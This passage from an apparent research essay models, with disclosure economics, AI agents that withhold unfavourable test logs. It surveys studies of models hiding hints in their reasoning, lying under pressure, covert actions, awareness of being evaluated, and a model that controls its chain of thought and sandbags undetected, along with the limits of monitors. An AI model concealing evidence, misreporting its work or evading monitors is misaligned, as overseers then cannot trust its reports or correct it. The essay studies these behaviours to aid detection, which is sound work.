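Suppose every agent has a log (q = 1), half of the agents are strategic, and the others attach their logs 80 percent of the time. Then A is 0.1, B is 0.5, k is 1/6 and T is about 0.29. Unraveling fails even though the evidence certainly exists and the overseer knows it. Ten percent of all agents omit their logs for no strategic reason and 14 percent withhold them strategically, so 59 percent of silences are strategic. The table shows how these figures change with q, λ and r.

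| q | λ | r | Threshold T | Agents with no log | Agents that omit a log | Agents that withhold a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | – | 0.24 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0% | 18% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 10% | 9% | 16% |

The last row contains all three kinds of silence. If the overseer ensured that every agent had a log, the threshold would fall only from 0.35 to 0.29. To restore unraveling, she would also need non-strategic agents to report every time, because even an omission rate of 1 percent leaves the threshold at 0.09.

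Smith notes that p in Dye's model can also cover managers who do not care about the share price, or who have information but cannot credibly convey it. This reading is exact if such managers never disclose, because r is then 0 and k is the share of managers who are uninformed or non-strategic. If they sometimes disclose, k is larger than the share who stay silent for non-strategic reasons. In the example, that share is 10 percent but k is 17 percent, because k is calculated without the non-strategic agents that attach their logs.

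Those agents also make disclosures that Dye's model rules out. In the example, about 12 percent of all agents attach a log that proves a quality below 0.29, and no strategic agent would attach such a log. Bertomeu and colleagues can represent these agents with a disclosure cost of minus infinity, the value they use for mandatory disclosure.

### Mixing honest and strategic senders

Dye and Anne Beyer later developed a model with two kinds of manager, described in Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* (2013). A "forthcoming" manager discloses his earnings forecast whenever he has one, so r is 1, while a "strategic" manager discloses it only when that serves his interest. Investors who see a bad forecast become more confident that the manager is forthcoming, so a strategic manager sometimes discloses bad news to improve his reputation. A strategic manager with a good reputation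 may exploit it by withholding bad news.

Beyer and Dye first assumed that each manager was either always forthcoming or always strategic. This sometimes led to contradictions, because strategic managers gained by disclosing forecasts just below the cut-off at which investors expected them to stop. The model became consistent when managers could be forthcoming in some periods and strategic in others. That version also suits a language model better, since the same model may omit a log by accident in one run and omit it in the next because of its effect on the rating. λ is then the chance that a particular run is strategic.

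When more agents are honest, the strategic ones withhold more. If 90 percent of agents have a log and all of them are strategic, the threshold below which they withhold it is 0.24. If half are strategic and the others always attach their logs, the threshold rises to 0.30. Fewer agents are hiding bad logs, so the overseer judges silence less harshly, and strategic agents withhold some logs they would otherwise have disclosed.

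In *Strategic Argumentation*, Dziuda (2006) found a similar effect with many pieces of evidence. An expert knows arguments for and against an option, and can reveal any of them but cannot prove he has revealed them all. He may be honest and reveal everything, or he may be a persuader who always favors the same option. When the listener expects honesty, the persuader exaggerates more.

The persuader also reveals some arguments against his own side, because an honest expert would rarely have only favorable ones. An agent with hundreds of tests could similarly report a few failures so that it seems careful. Dziuda shows that unless the report is very balanced, the listener should count only the favorable arguments, because she can't infer from the concessions how many other unfavorable arguments the expert has concealed.

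### When omission depends on what the evidence shows

So far, non-strategic omission has only made silence less informative. This follows from the assumption that r is constant. To see what happens without it, suppose that every agent has a log and none is strategic, so q is 1 and λ is 0. If r(x) is the reporting rate for a log that proves quality x, the silence value is

μ − Cov(x, r(x)) / (1 − E[r(x)]),

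where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents report good logs more often than bad ones. Three reporting rates, each of which leaves half of the agents silent, give three different answers:

| Reporting rate | Which logs the agents tend to omit | Silence value |
|---|---|---|
| r(x) = 1/2 | any | 1/2 |
| r(x) = x | bad ones | 1/3 |
| r(x) = 1 − x | good ones | 2/3 |

In the first case, the overseer learns nothing from silence. In the second, she should lower her estimate to 1/3, as she would in Dye's model at p = 0.25, even though half of the silent agents in Dye's model are hiding a bad log and none are here. The skeptical inference requires only that omission correlate with content, whether or not strategy causes the correlation.

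The overseer can tell the two cases apart by looking at the logs that agents attach. In Dye's model, no attached log proves a quality below 1/3, whereas one in nine does when r(x) = x.

In the third case, silence is good news. Many programs print a message only when something goes wrong, and an agent might similarly mention failed tests and pass over successful ones. Silence can be good news even when the sender is free to hide evidence. In an example from *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (2020), a receiver decides whether to approve a design. Good designs never produce evidence. Bad designs produce one of two kinds of bad evidence or none, each with probability 1/3, and the sender may conceal any evidence. If half of all designs are good and senders show all bad evidence, silence raises the chance that the design is good from 1/2 to 3/4. If senders hide all of it,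 the chance stays at 1/2, and concealment cannot lower it further because good designs always result in silence.

*Voluntary Disclosure and the Internal Information Environment of the Firm* (Peris, 2024) is the closest precedent for a content-dependent rate in Dye's own setting. Every manager in this model is strategic, but the probability that he is informed depends on the news. Peris calls a firm conservative if bad news reaches the manager more readily, and aggressive if good news does. Middle managers who keep problems from their superiors, as they reportedly did at the retailer Kmart, make a firm aggressive.

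Suppose three quarters of agents have a test log, and all of them are strategic. In the conservative case, 90 percent of agents with below-average software have a log, compared with 60 percent of those with above-average software. In the aggressive case, the figures are reversed.

| | Conservative | No dependence | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality of agents without a log | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
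| Threshold T, also the silence value | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Agents that attach a log | 40% | 50% | 59% |

When bad results are the easiest to obtain, an agent without a log probably has good software. Observers therefore assign a higher value to the software of a silent agent, which benefits agents who strategically withhold bad logs. So a company that is good at bringing problems to its manager's attention may tell investors less about them. Peris also finds that greater uncertainty about the firm's value reduces disclosure in conservative firms and increases it in aggressive ones, whereas it has no effect in the standard version of Dye's model. Bertomeu and colleagues find that the equilibrium remains unique when the chance of having information depends on value.

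Non-strategic omission has the same effect as a missing log. Suppose every agent has a log, 10 percent are strategic, and the rest report a quality of x at the rate r(x) = 1 − x. Strategic agents then stay silent below a threshold of 0.62. A strategic agent whose log proves a quality of 0.6 is above average, but it stays silent because the overseer will probably take it for one of the many agents that did well and didn't mention it. In Dye's model, an above-average agent with a log would always report it.

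### Two effects of skepticism

In the unraveling argument, skepticism gives the overseer the right estimate of silent agents and also makes agents disclose. When agents are not strategic, skepticism can still give the overseer the right estimate without making them disclose.

The first effect works with any sender. Suppose again that no agent is strategic and r(x) = x. If the overseer ignores silence and rates silent agents at 1/2, her average squared error on them is 1/12. Lowering the rating to 1/3 reduces the error to 1/18. To make this correction, she needs to know the average quality of silent agents' software, but not why the agents were silent.

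The second effect occurs only if the sender's reporting responds to the rating. If the agents are strategic and all have logs, an overseer who rates silence at 0 gets every log. The same rating gets her no additional logs from non-strategic agents, and it raises her average squared error on the silent ones to 1/6, twice the error when she ignored silence.

With a mixed population, rating silence harshly makes the overseer's ratings more accurate for some agents and less accurate for others. In the example with q = 1, λ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, suppose she rates silence at 0 instead of 0.29. The 14 percent of agents that were withholding logs now attach them, and she learns the quality of their software exactly. But 10 percent of agents still omit their logs, and she underrates them by 0.5 on average instead of 0.21. Over all agents, her average squared error doubles from 0.017 to 0.033. Rating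 silence at 0.29 gives the smallest error, even when she takes into account how the strategic agents would respond to other ratings.

An overseer can test which effect to expect by changing the rating for silence, telling the agents, and seeing whether their reports change. News from outside, such as a user's report of a fault, provides a similar test. It can lead strategic agents to produce logs they had been withholding, but agents that had simply left their logs out would have no reason to produce them.

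### Whether training makes omission strategic

One objection to this distinction is that developers train language models on ratings. If reports that omit bad results get higher ratings, training will make such reports more common. The model will then omit evidence as a strategic sender would, even if it never considers the rating.

Training can make a behavior more common without the model choosing anything, because training acts on variation that is already there. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training on people's preferences between a model's outputs. In an idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βR), then rescales the results to add up to 1. R is the output's reward, and β measures how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Training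 therefore makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with e^(βR) in the untrained model.

The test log shows how this could produce strategic-looking omission. Suppose an untrained model attaches its log half the time, whatever the log shows. Its raters give a report with a log a rating of x and a report without one a rating of s. After training, the reporting rate is

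r(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − s))).

If the raters ignore silence, so that s is 1/2, and β is 10, the result is as follows:

| Quality the log proves | Reporting rate before training | Reporting rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 95% |

Before training, the overseer could infer nothing from an agent's silence. After training, the average quality of silent agents is 0.28. As β increases, the reporting rate approaches a sharp threshold at s, the same threshold a strategic agent would use.

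Training can also reproduce the second effect of skepticism. If the raters keep correcting s to match the true average of silent agents and the developers keep retraining the model, s settles at about 0.15 for β = 10 and closer to 0 for larger β, as in the unraveling argument. The raters' skepticism makes the model disclose more, although no agent reasons about what its silence will convey.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) presents a case in which skepticism acts through training in this way. An agent has installed a graphics driver and can either stop there or try to install a second program, CUDA. If the installation fails, the agent can let the error appear in the log or suppress it. The human rater sees only the log. To her, stopping after the driver is worth 1, a successful installation 11 and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure carries an additional penalty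 h.

If the log contains no mention of CUDA, the rater assigns probability π to the agent having hidden a failure, and otherwise assumes that it stopped after the driver. She therefore rates the log 1 − π(5 + h). The agent gains by hiding a failure if this rating is above −4, which means π is below 5/(5 + h). With a penalty of h = 5, training selects an agent that suppresses errors if the rater's suspicion is below one half. If her suspicion is above one half and the installation is likely enough to succeed, training selects an agent that logs errors openly. In simulations, the switch occurred at exactly the threshold given by the formula.

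Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose installing CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of success, so the agent ought to stop after installing the driver. With a penalty of 5 and a suspicion of 0.6, the rater would rate the resulting silent log −5. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, so training selects the attempt, even though stopping is worth 1. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up something of value to make a better impression.

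A second example from Lang and colleagues suggests that training can also undermine a convention that silence is good news. The installer prints only errors, so a quiet log may mean success. To the rater, a quiet success is worth 6, skipping the installation 1 and a failure 0. But skipping it produces the same quiet log as a success, without the risk of a visible error. If an installation succeeds 90 percent of the time and a more detailed log lowers the payoff by 1, training selects an agent that skips the installation whenever the rater is more than 70 percent confident that a quiet log means success. If she is less confident, it selects an agent that installs with the detailed log. It never selects one that installs quietly, although that would be best for the rater.

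Some evidence suggests that training on ratings has effects of this kind in real models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined paltering, the use of selected true statements to mislead someone. Paltering was associated with a drop in the user's utility of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. These figures measure how harmful paltering was, not how often it occurred.

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the responses with reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. For about 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When they sampled several new answers to each of these questions and kept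 the one with the highest score, agreement became more common as the number of samples grew. It became less common for the other questions. Ratings can therefore push a model either way, and we can't assume they favor omitting bad results without checking what the raters reward. Agreeing with a user is also a different behavior from leaving out a test log.

The objection also depends on conditions that often fail. One is that the model must sometimes disclose the evidence before training, because this kind of training only changes how often existing behavior occurs. If the untrained model attaches a log in one run out of a thousand, and doing so raises its rating by 0.5, training with β = 10 increases this to about 13 percent of runs. If the model never mentions a sign of a fault because it cannot put that information into words, there are no mentions for training to reinforce.

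The content of the evidence must also be able to affect what the model does. An agent that attaches or omits log files without reading them cannot learn to omit the bad ones. Training could change only how often it attaches logs, so its silence would remain uninformative. The same is true if raters prefer short reports whatever they contain. And if developers score only whether the software works, the rating does not depend on the report.

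Even where selection produces the correlation, the trained model may differ from a strategic sender once training stops. Take the model in the table, whose raters gave silence a rating of 1/2, and suppose a new overseer correctly rates it at 0.28. A strategic agent with a log that proves 0.4 would now attach it and gain 0.12. The trained model still omits that log 73 percent of the time, because its reporting rate reflects the old raters' ratings. The new overseer's lower rating of silence won't produce more logs unless the model is retrained on her ratings.

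## Why language models leave things out

A report without a log looks the same whether the agent had no log, left it out by accident or withheld it. To separate these causes, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the report changes too, or examine what the model was processing when it wrote the report. Four questions help:

1. Does a direct question bring the fact out?
2. Does the omission rate change with the stakes?
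3. Does the model omit unfavorable facts more often than favorable ones?
4. Do the model's reasoning or activations refer to the fact?

### Four tests and their limits

The easiest test is to ask directly. Suppose 100 agents have attached no log. Of these, 40 have none, 30 are careless and left theirs out by accident, and 30 are strategic and withheld theirs. The overseer asks each agent whether it has a log. All of the careless agents say yes, and so do half of the strategic ones. Of the 45 agents that say yes, 15 (33 percent) are strategic. Of the 55 that say no, 15 (27 percent) are. The overseer has learned a good deal about which agents have logs but little about which are strategic, since the chance that any of these agents was strategic was already 30 percent before she asked.

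As the experiment on line lengths suggests, a question may also create the very ability to report that the overseer was trying to detect.

Raising the stakes may not reveal that an agent is withholding logs strategically. In Dye's model, making every rating ten times as valuable doesn't change the threshold T, because an agent with a log still compares x with the silence value. The stakes matter only if something else discourages the agent from withholding logs, such as an aversion to deceiving people or a risk of getting caught. Removing the incentive is more informative, because an agent that omits bad logs only when somebody will rate its report is responding to the rating.

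An agent may also omit failures more often than passes even if it has no tendency to hide them. A passing test may print one line and a failing test two hundred, and the software that shortens the agent's input may delete long entries first. A fair comparison needs good and bad results of the same length, at the same position in the input.

The tests of stakes and favorability work best together. Suppose an experimenter runs an agent many times, varying both what the log shows and whether the report affects a rating, and finds these omission rates:

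| | Log shows a failure | Log shows only passes |
|---|---|---|
| Report affects the rating | 40% | 15% |
| Report does not affect the rating | 22% | 15% |

The agent omits 15 percent of logs regardless of what they show. It omits failures 7 percentage points more often than that even when nothing depends on the report. The remaining 18 points appear only when there is a rating, so they are the best estimate of strategic withholding. They may understate the effect of incentives, because a model can learn to omit failures from the ratings it received in training and keep doing so when there is no rating. The experimenter needs about 480 runs for each cell of the table to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 15 and 22 percent at the usual significance level.

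The last test is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write before their answer and that users often don't see. If the chain of thought mentions the failed login test and the report doesn't, the agent had put the evidence into words, so inability can't explain the omission. If the chain of thought also discusses how the failure would affect the rating, strategic withholding is by far the most likely explanation. A chain of thought that never mentions the failure proves little, because information can affect a report without being put into words. A probe, by contrast, may find information that had no effect on the report.

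### Facts lost in a long text

Some omissions have no plausible motive. In a multi-needle retrieval test, researchers place several unrelated facts in a long text and ask the model for all of them. The question is direct, and no fact is more flattering than another, so a missing fact suggests that the model couldn't retrieve it. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* summarizes the system card (a safety and capability report) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The model did worse on this kind of retrieval than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although it was better at software engineering and following instructions. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that is better at programming will write a more complete report.

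Small error rates matter when there is a lot to report. If an agent recovers each of 20 test results with probability 0.98, it recovers all of them only 67 percent of the time. These errors can also correlate with bad news by accident. Suppose an agent has the most trouble recalling the middle of a long job, as the experiments on repeated games weakly suggested. If tests fail most often in the middle, when the code is half finished, the agent will leave out failures more often than passes.

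### Hints that models use and do not mention

Researchers can also plant the evidence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to the summary of their results in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent.

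Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. The training scored only outcomes, so a chain of thought that mentioned the hint would have earned the same reward as one that didn't. Since the reward did not directly favor silence, what looks like concealment may have arisen because training made the shortcut automatic.

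Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Five kinds of written hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Young measured acknowledgment of the hints in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, any telltale phrase counted as an acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining cases.

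| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% | 97% |
| Hidden data on the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% | 81% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79% | 88% |

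The overall rate was 70 percent by the first measure and 83 percent by the second. The gap was large for the professor hint, probably because the reasoning mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds. The second measure is closer to disclosure for an overseer who wants to know that a hint existed, but she may wrongly conclude from such reasoning that the model ignored the professor.

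According to Sonnet, rates for individual models ranged from 40 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 90 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes this difference partly to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. The reporting rate r is therefore not a fixed property of a model, and an overseer can't apply a figure from one experiment to another kind of evidence.

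Some of the switches were probably coincidences, so the model had no influence to report in those cases. Young also tried a hint without words, moving the suggested answer to the first position, which produced only 186 switches in about 6,000 runs. If all of these happened by chance, and chance switches were equally common with the other hints, chance switches would make up 29 percent of the 650 cases in the first row of the table. If none of the chance switches came with an acknowledgment, the acknowledgment rate among the remaining cases would be about 50 percent instead of 36 percent.

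Models acknowledged using a stolen answer key more often than most of the other hints, by either measure, even though it is the most discreditable thing in the table. If models omitted unfavorable facts to look good, they should have acknowledged this one least. The result counts against strategic concealment, though not decisively, because the hints weren't equally conspicuous and the one about the answer key included an explicit instruction to use the information.

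Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model mentioned 95 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A strategic model might hide help to get credit for solving a puzzle alone. But the model may also have mentioned harmful hints more often because they conflicted with its own working and needed explaining, whereas helpful hints agreed with it.

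The largest gap in Young's data is between the reasoning and the final answer. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of their chains of thought and 29 percent of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. Inability can't explain these omissions, because the model had just stated the fact in its reasoning. But the prompt told models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, whether or not that reasoning mentions a hint. To show suppression, one would have to compare how often answers mention the hint with how often they mention equally important steps in the reasoning. Asking the model afterward what had influenced its answer would also help.

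*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which uses three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for one answer, and the model might then choose that answer because of those arguments. Its written reasoning would accurately describe how it reached the answer but leave out the professor's opinion. The overseer would still lack a fact she needs, so this argument concerns the model's honesty more than the value of its report.

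### Statements that change under pressure

The hint experiments give a model no clear reason to hide anything. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses situations that do, such as writing a press statement for an organization that would benefit from a falsehood. Each of its about 1,500 examples concerns a fact that the researchers can check. Besides giving the model a prompt that applies pressure, they ask it a neutral question about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

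This method separates honesty from accuracy, so a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood doesn't count as lying. Of the 30 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 45 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). These models are now several generations old, so the rates matter less than the method.

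MASK uses the direct question and a simple version of the stakes test, in which pressure is either present or absent. It counts an answer as a lie only if the model consistently gave the contrary answer when nothing was at stake, so inability can't explain the lies. As a further check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o to step out of its assigned role and say whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their classification in 84 percent of the clear cases.

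The nature of the pressure is less clear. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt in MASK. In the one most like the test log, the model's instructions contain private facts and encourage it to give the user a different story. A model that complies may be following its instructions, not trying to get a better rating. The user has reason to distrust its silence in either case, but a developer who changed the rating might see no effect. Adding an instruction to be honest made Llama 2 models lie less, with improvements of 12 points in one version and 9 in another.

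MASK measures false statements and deliberately excludes omissions. Its honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score. This matters in practice because no model that Ren and colleagues show was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent, so it must have evaded, refused or lacked a consistent belief in at least another 27 percent. MASK is still in use, and the blog post *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) lists it among the measures that Anthropic reports for that model. An overseer who relies on such scores should also check how often the model evaded.

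### Senders with a stake in the estimate

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) replaced verbal pressure with an explicit payoff. It used Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, in which messages can't be verified and sending them doesn't directly affect payoffs. Unlike Dye's model, this one doesn't assume verifiable evidence, but the sender still has to decide how much to reveal.

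Suppose an agent knows the quality of its software, x, on a scale from 0 to 1, but has no log to prove it. It wants the overseer to give a rating of x + b. The overseer can't trust an exact figure, because the agent would gain by exaggerating. If b is 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", which the overseer rates at the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.13 and 0.63. An agent with a quality of exactly 0.26 wants a rating of 0.38, which is halfway between the two ratings, so it is indifferent between the messages. Every other agent prefers the true message. A smaller bias allows more detail, with three intervals at b = 0.08, four at 0.04 and seven at 0.01.

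Hasani Balyani and colleagues collected 39,569 messages from eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They varied b and used prompts that told the models to maximize their payoff, to be honest, or to do neither. The models typically stated the true value plus b rather than a vague interval. At b = 0.12, their messages carried 82 percent of the available information, compared with 18 percent in the theoretical equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which too often gave unusable replies. Messages became somewhat less informative as b grew, but it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed payoff or honesty.

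Some of the models could have sent vaguer messages. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other models almost never did.

The receiver in this study was a statistical procedure that learned from the messages, so it could subtract b and recover the truth. With such a receiver, the sender's average loss from revealing everything is b² = 0.014, compared with 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. Honesty was therefore also better for the sender, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what models would do if vagueness were better for the sender.

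The same messages also fit a less flattering interpretation, that the sender expects the receiver to take them at face value. Such a sender should state exactly x + b, because the receiver will then give the rating that maximizes the sender's payoff. An experiment could distinguish this from transparency by telling the models that the receiver knows b and will correct for it.

Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, tested language models in a game where concealing information does help players win. In The Chameleon, all players but one, the chameleon, know a secret word, and each player in turn says a related word. The other players must identify the chameleon, and they lose if the chameleon can guess the secret from their words. In four-player games with 16 possible words, GPT-5 players identified a GPT-5 chameleon 64 percent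 of the time but never won, because their words gave the secret away. They would have won 23 percent of games if they had ignored the secret and always voted for the first player.

The other models that Karabag and colleagues tested also revealed too much when they knew the secret. The researchers found that an instruction to conceal more was clearly detectable in the models' activations but hardly changed how they played. Pushing the activations further in the same direction did make the models conceal more. The models apparently represented how much to conceal but did not act on it strongly. This gives an overseer only limited reassurance, because leaving out a test log doesn't require the skill needed to hint at a word without revealing it.

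### Covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe joint tests that come closer to strategic withholding. Apollo Research evaluates AI models for deceptive behavior. The tests included 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. They measured covert actions, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The situations made covert action useful for some goal that a model had received, inferred or acquired in training, though nobody told the models to act covertly.

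OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13 percent of cases and its o4-mini in 8.7 percent. After OpenAI trained both models to read and apply written rules against covert action, the rates fell to 0.4 and 0.3 percent. These figures don't estimate how often a model omits a bad test result in ordinary work, because they count distortion as well as withholding and average over situations designed to elicit covert action. In a separate set of conversations modeled on real use, the same kind of training reduced deception from 31.4 to 14.2 percent. OpenAI measured this differently and doesn't consider the two sets of results comparable.

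The tests relied on the models' chains of thought, and editing those chains also provided a version of the stakes test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements about being evaluated from o3's reasoning, and less common when they added them. Inability can't easily explain a change that depends on whether the reasoning mentions an evaluation. But mentioning an evaluation might also prompt the model to follow its rules, so the result needn't mean that o3 was trying to avoid detection.

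This effect complicates the large drop after training, because the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being evaluated. The rate rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent of cases for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. Even if every additional mention had prevented a covert action, this would explain only about 2 points of the 13-point drop for o3 and about half of the drop for o4-mini. Awareness that the models did not mention could explain more. Apollo Research also found that an experimental training run with no safety content raised such mentions from 2.0 to 20.6 percent, which makes low rates of covert action in newer models harder to interpret.

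### What system cards report

Developers' own reports contain some evidence on omission. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a commentary, describes a test in which Anthropic gave the model a search tool, told it that users would not see the results, and inserted fake ones. The model sometimes showed what the commentary calls "lying by omission", specifically about Anthropic. It had the evidence at least in the sense that the results were in its input. Inserting equally damaging results about an unrelated company would show whether the model was protecting its developer or avoiding damaging claims in general.

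OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly affects how far researchers can trust the test based on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text.

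The same system card describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. OpenAI regards Astra as better aligned, and its other alignment evaluations support this. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote fewer incriminating things would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

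Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an agent is withholding a failed test, and the agent's chain of thought contains no sign of this. The probability falls to 4 percent if agents that withhold evidence reveal it in their reasoning 90 percent of the time, but only to 18 percent if they reveal it half the time.

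## Finding out whether the model has evidence

An overseer can sometimes look for evidence herself. If she finds a test log in the agent's working folder, she knows that the agent has one, and the unraveling argument applies to that agent again. More often she has only some chance of finding out whether the agent has evidence.

In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye (1998) extended his model to investors who may learn whether a firm has received information, but not what the information is. The more likely they are to learn this, the lower the threshold below which the firm withholds. Investors bid for the firm in a sealed-bid auction, and they allow for the likelihood that the winner will be someone who has not noticed that the firm is hiding something. As a result, when each investor becomes more likely to learn whether the firm has information, the expected price first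 falls and then rises.

### A chance of getting caught

The test log shows how this works without an auction. Suppose the overseer discovers a withheld log with probability d but cannot read it. She rates an agent that she catches at T/2, the average of the logs that agents withhold. A silent agent that she does not catch gets a higher rating, S, because it may have no log. An agent at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and taking its chances, so

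T = d(T/2) + (1 − d)S.

S is the average quality of the silent agents she has not caught, which include all those without logs and a share 1 − d of those withholding one. Substituting this average gives

(1 − p)(1 − d)T² + p(2 − d)T = p(1 − d).

With p = 0.25, the solutions are:

| Chance d of detecting a withheld log | Threshold T | Rating if caught | Rating if silent and not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
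| 0 | 0.33 | – | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

As d approaches 1, T approaches 0 and every agent with a log discloses it, even though the overseer doesn't fine those she catches. Agents without logs also benefit, because when she searches a silent agent and finds nothing, she has more reason to believe that the agent has no log.

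That last effect also makes withholding more attractive to an agent that expects not to be caught. Ebert and Schneider (2017), in *Is there more voluntary disclosure if investors are better informed?*, analyze the same two forces. Better detection raises the reward for successful withholding but makes success less likely. They find that, for a large set of distributions, the lower chance of success outweighs the higher reward, which confirms Dye's result.

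They also show that the result reverses if the overseer can read the logs she finds. A caught agent then receives x, the same rating it would have had by disclosing, so it loses nothing by staying silent. With d = 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.39. The overseer still ends up knowing more, because her own search reduces the share of existing logs that she never sees from 33 to 19 percent.

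Rumors can have a similar effect. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024), investors also see a public report of the firm's value. The report may be accurate or pure noise, and is more likely to be accurate if the manager is informed. Suppose a user claims that the software has a quality of 0.8 and the agent attaches no log. An agent with a log proving 0.8 would have shown it, so the overseer concludes that the claim is probably noise. Noise is more common when the agent has no log, so the overseer also thinks it more likely that the agent has none. In the paper's model, managers withhold more when such reports exist, although the market does not necessarily end up with less information overall.

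### False alarms

Ebert and Schneider assume that investors never suspect a manager who has nothing, but real detectors produce such false positives. Suppose the overseer's detector flags a proportion a of the agents without logs, and that she knows a and rates flagged agents at their true average. The table gives the threshold for p = 0.25.

| False alarm rate a | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
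| 0 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The last column is discouraging. Even a detector that finds every withheld log does not restore unraveling if it sometimes flags agents that have no log. Some doubt then remains about whether a flagged agent has a log, and as in Dye's original model, even a small doubt has a large effect.

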